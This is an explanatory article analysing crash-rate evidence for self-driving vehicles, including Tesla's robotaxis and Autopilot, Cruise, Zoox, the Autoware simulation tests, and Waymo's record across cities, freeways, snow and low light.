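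The intervals allow for chance in the number of crashes but not for error in the share, so the real uncertainty is wider. Tesla's robotaxis also run in Dallas and Houston, where the human crash rate may differ. These data don't show whether the robotaxis crash more or less often than average drivers. A result as good as Waymo's is possible but unlikely, since it would need both the most favorable share and some luck.

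Driverless crashes per million miles fell from about 24 before July to about 10 from July through September, although Motorhead interprets the monthly crash counts as a sign of worsening performance. Those counts rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew faster. According to the Chinese report, the cumulative driverless distance at the end of September was about eight times what it had been three months earlier, so the cars drove roughly 250,000 miles with 6 crashes before July, and 1.75 million miles with 18 crashes after. Part of the fall may be luck, because the earlier rate is based on only six crashes.

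Tesla, in turn, has overstated how safe its cars are. In July it told investors that they had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents," according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. The federal record already included at least six driverless Tesla crashes by then, so the claim is true only if none of them was notable.

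### What the Tesla accounts add

For most of its robotaxi service's first year, Tesla marked every account of its crashes as confidential. In May 2026 it released all 17 accounts it had filed. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, but found a few concerning. EVwire put the average speed at 5.9 mph and noted that in several cases a car, scooter, bus or pedicab had hit a stopped Tesla. Such a low speed is consistent with a share in the twenties, since Teoh and colleagues kept 24 percent of crashes in which the self-driving car was going 1 to 5 mph and 26 percent of those at 6 to 10 mph.

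Tesla also lets remote staff drive its cars, and Motorhead counts five crashes that happened while they were driving, three of them since the cars went driverless. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. In July 2025, for example, an operator took over a car that would not move forward, turned left, and drove it up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Motorhead found no crash of this kind in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, whose remote staff advise the car but do not steer it.

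Some coverage claims more than this evidence supports. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, writes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but those reports only include takeovers when there was a crash. Electrek (2026) makes the sounder point that Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators step in, so nobody can calculate how often they fail.

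The eight crashes in Loynds's headline involve the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, which began carrying passengers in Austin on September 3. Four happened in driverless operation and four with a person supervising, in places as far apart as Utah and Pennsylvania. They range from contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph to a 53 mph crash in Florida whose injury outcome is unknown. The Cybercab's crash rate cannot be calculated without separate mileage for it.

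### Why Tesla's driver-assistance figures answer a different question

Tesla also publishes a much more favorable figure, reporting one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven by cars using its Autopilot driver assistance in the third quarter of 2025. EVMagz gives the comparison figure for American drivers in general as one crash per 702,000 miles, which makes Autopilot look nine times safer. Autopilot and the newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are both Level 2 systems, which a human must supervise.

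Suppose that a system would crash every 50,000 miles on its own, and that an alert driver catches 99 of every 100 mistakes. Together they would crash once every 5 million miles, which would look excellent even though the software alone would crash far more often than an average driver. A crash rate measured under supervision therefore doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the system and how much from the driver. It also leaves out the miles at difficult junctions where drivers switch the system off.

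Part of the ninefold gap comes from the cars and their owners. Teslas driven without Autopilot had one crash per 963,000 miles, 27 percent fewer crashes per mile than the general figure. Autopilot's advantage over those cars is 6.6-fold.

The roads differ too. According to Motorhead, only 36 percent of the miles in Tesla's FSD report of November 2025 were off the highway, rising to 42 percent in the October 2026 report. Nationally, freeways carry about 24 percent of car and light-truck miles, and in 2022 cars had about a third as many police-reported crashes per mile on freeways as on other roads. If average drivers did 60 percent of their driving on freeways, their overall crash rate would fall by about 30 percent with no change in how they drove. The same adjustment would lower Autopilot's 6.6 to about 4.6. This estimate is rough, because Tesla's "highway" may include roads that the national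 data do not count as freeways, and it still includes the effect of the human supervisor.

The trend in more serious crashes is less favorable to Tesla. Motorhead counts 414 non-highway crashes with an airbag deployment in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026, up 186 percent on the year before, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. Allowing for the shift toward city driving, the total distance would have had to grow to about two and a half to three times its earlier level for the risk per mile to stay the same. FSD subscriptions grew by 67 percent, but they are a poor measure of miles, since people may be using the system more and the crash counts also include Autopilot. Federal filings also continue to record deaths. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more crashes in which one of the systems was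 reportedly on, but the redacted records leave its role unclear.

### Cruise, Zoox, trucks and the Chinese fleets

For Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the federal files record crashes but not miles driven. Of the 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged police-reportable or possibly so, 32 were in San Francisco. Average drivers would have had 32 crashes over about 13 million miles at the Institute's rate for the wider urban area, or over about 5.5 million miles at the city's own rate. Cruise's cars were safer than average only if they drove more miles than that in San Francisco, and the break-even mileage differs by a factor of more than two depending on which rate is used.

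The mix of crashes weakly suggests that Cruise did worse than Waymo. T-bone collisions made up 29 percent of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17 percent of Waymo's. The researchers thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of its crashes (9 of 41), compared with 16 percent for Waymo (10 of 64), but chance could easily explain that difference. Cruise also drove mostly in San Francisco, where more collisions at junctions should be expected. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, which is good evidence of a serious fault, but one event isn't enough to estimate how often such crashes happen.

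There is even less data on Zoox. Its mileage is also missing, and the researchers kept only 10 of its 53 crashes. They thought its car was, or may have been, the main contributor to one of those 10.

Driverless trucks differ from Waymo's taxis in nearly every way that affects crash rates. They drive mostly on freeways, and a loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, about twenty times as much as a car. A fair test would compare a truck fleet with professional drivers on the same highways and look closely at injuries to people in other vehicles, since trucks could have a low crash rate but a high death rate. NHTSA does not collect truck operators' mileage either.

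American crash records can't show whether the result holds for the large fleets in China, such as Baidu's Apollo Go, because the federal order covers only American roads. A comparison would need a list of those fleets' crashes with a stated threshold for inclusion, their driverless miles, and a human crash rate for the same Chinese city. The human rate may be the hardest to get right, because American corrections for unreported crashes come from American telephone surveys, and a street full of scooters and pedestrians has a different mix of crashes from one in Phoenix. A large mileage total with few known accidents is not enough, since the number of known accidents depends on who counts them and what they count.

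### An open-source system that crashes a thousand times as often

Self-driving systems differ from each other far more than average drivers differ from careful ones. Henry Liu, the Michigan researcher who doubted the comparisons with Waymo, and his colleagues ran two kinds of test on Autoware.Universe, free software that many research groups use for Level 4 driving (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*).

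The first resembled a driving exam with 14 skills, such as following a car or turning left across traffic. The researchers ran each situation three times and failed the software on a skill if it hit anything in any run. It passed 6 of the 14. It hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk, and it collided in 71 percent of cases where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane.

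The second test estimated a crash rate in a simulation of the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles there, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Waiting for crashes that rare would take too long, so the researchers made the surrounding drivers do dangerous things much more often than real people do, and weighted each crash to correct for this. For instance, if the simulator makes sudden cut-ins a thousand times too common, a crash that follows from one counts as a thousandth of a crash.

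In simulated daytime driving, in good weather with a 30 mph limit, Autoware had 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one about every 330 miles, a thousand times the human rate. The researchers say the software may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Even if the simulation exaggerated its crash rate tenfold, Autoware would still crash a hundred times as often as people. Self-driving cars therefore have no single crash rate, and an average across companies would mostly reflect which of them drove the most.

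Tests like these might also help when mileage data is missing, because a regulator could run them on any company's system before it carries passengers. The same team tested a Tesla running a 2024 version of FSD on two of the skills on the real track, and it passed both. Two skills are far too few to rate the system, and the team meant only to show that the method works on a real car.

### Waymo in new cities

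Waymo's result might not hold when the company moves somewhere new. In the Institute's study, Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was not lower than the human rate, but Waymo had only 2 crashes in 555,000 miles there. The confidence interval runs from 87 percent below the human rate to 3.7 times the human rate, so the Austin figure is too uncertain to support or contradict the results elsewhere.

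By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, compared with 68 expected under its own benchmark. The Institute's lower human crash rate gives about 30 expected, and the reduction is still at least a third at the unfavorable end of the interval. Atlanta had a similar result over fewer miles, with 7 injury crashes and 56 expected. Waymo started in both cities after Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it has had fewer injury crashes than expected in a new city at least twice.

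Waymo's crash rate may still be higher in its first months in a city than later. In San Francisco, its rate of police-reportable crashes was 2.44 per million miles in 2023, based on 6 crashes, and 1.41 in 2024. In Phoenix it fell from 1.53 to 0.96. Either fall could be due to chance, but San Francisco's 2023 rate was only about 10 percent below the Institute's human rate for the region that year. The 82 percent may therefore not apply to a service that has just started. Waymo now runs in 13 areas but publishes comparisons for only five, because it has driven too few miles in the others.

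### Freeways, snow and low light

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has only "limited miles" on them, and it plans to report them separately once a statistical comparison is possible. The 82 percent figure therefore does not apply to freeway trips.

The human crash rate on freeways is low, which makes it harder to show that a self-driving fleet does better. In Phoenix, where people have 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles, a fleet would have to drive about 4.3 million freeway miles without an injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it was better. In Atlanta, where the human rate is 2.4, it would need 1.25 million. Waymo paused freeway driving in November, so it is not adding freeway miles for now. Crashes on fast roads are also worse. Teoh and colleagues judged 18 percent of self-driving crashes reportable on roads with limits of 25 mph or less,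 but 44 percent on roads above 45 mph, although the second figure comes from only 16 crashes.

Waymo acknowledges that none of the five areas gets appreciable snowfall, so its comparison includes little driving in snow by either its cars or humans. Snow hides lane markings, can cover sensors and lengthens stopping distances. A car braking from 25 mph needs about 30 feet on dry pavement, but about 105 on packed snow if its tires grip only two-sevenths as well. Human drivers also crash more in snow, so it is unclear how the comparison would change. Waymo is already testing cars in downtown Detroit with nobody in the front seats, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*, and a winter there will provide better evidence than extrapolating from Phoenix. The evidence on rain is limited but not alarming. Two of the 64 driverless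 Waymo crashes in the Institute's study, or 3 percent, happened on wet roads, compared with 5 percent of human crashes.

A 2024 study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, the most quoted warning that driving conditions matter, compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 of human-driven ones. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the study found that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most matched situations but 5.25 times more likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times more likely when turning.

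These odds are hard to compare with Waymo's rates. The 2,100 crashes include cars with driver assistance, in which a person was responsible for the driving. They also come from reports that companies filed with California and NHTSA, which include contacts too minor to appear in the police records used for human drivers. The study also had no mileage data, so its odds can reflect when the cars were on the road. Suppose that people do 5 percent of their driving at dawn and dusk, that a taxi fleet does 20 percent, and that both have the same crash rate per mile at all hours. Dawn and dusk would then account for 20 percent of the fleet's crashes and 5 percent of human drivers' crashes, an odds ratio of 4.75, even though the fleet was no more dangerous at those times.

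Low light remains an open question. The Institute's study cannot check it either, because Teoh and colleagues grouped dawn and dusk with daylight and had no mileage by hour. The evidence on turning is better, at least for Waymo. Its injury crashes have fallen most at intersections, and Jang found that crashes in which one car turns across another's path are unusually rare among driverless cars. If a system struggled with turns in general, these crashes should be unusually common.

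### New software and larger fleets

Waymo's published crash rates combine miles from every software release, and the newest miles count most because the fleet has grown so quickly. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd found that Google's self-driving cars, Waymo's predecessors, had 64 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo's own early study put the reduction at 55 percent, and the Institute's latest figure is 68 percent. The methods differ, so these figures do not show a trend, but they offer some reassurance that the advantage has lasted through nearly a decade of changes to the software and the cars. A company with 2 million driverless miles has no such history, and one bad release could change its record completely.

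As a company's fleet grows, its cars begin to hit each other, as two pairs of Cruise cars did in minor sideswipes in April and May 2023. But the rear-end crashes that Waymo's cars still have should become rarer as fewer people drive around them. Larger fleets are probably safer overall if the cars drive as Waymo's do. They would not be safer with a system like Autoware, whose crashes came from its own mistakes.
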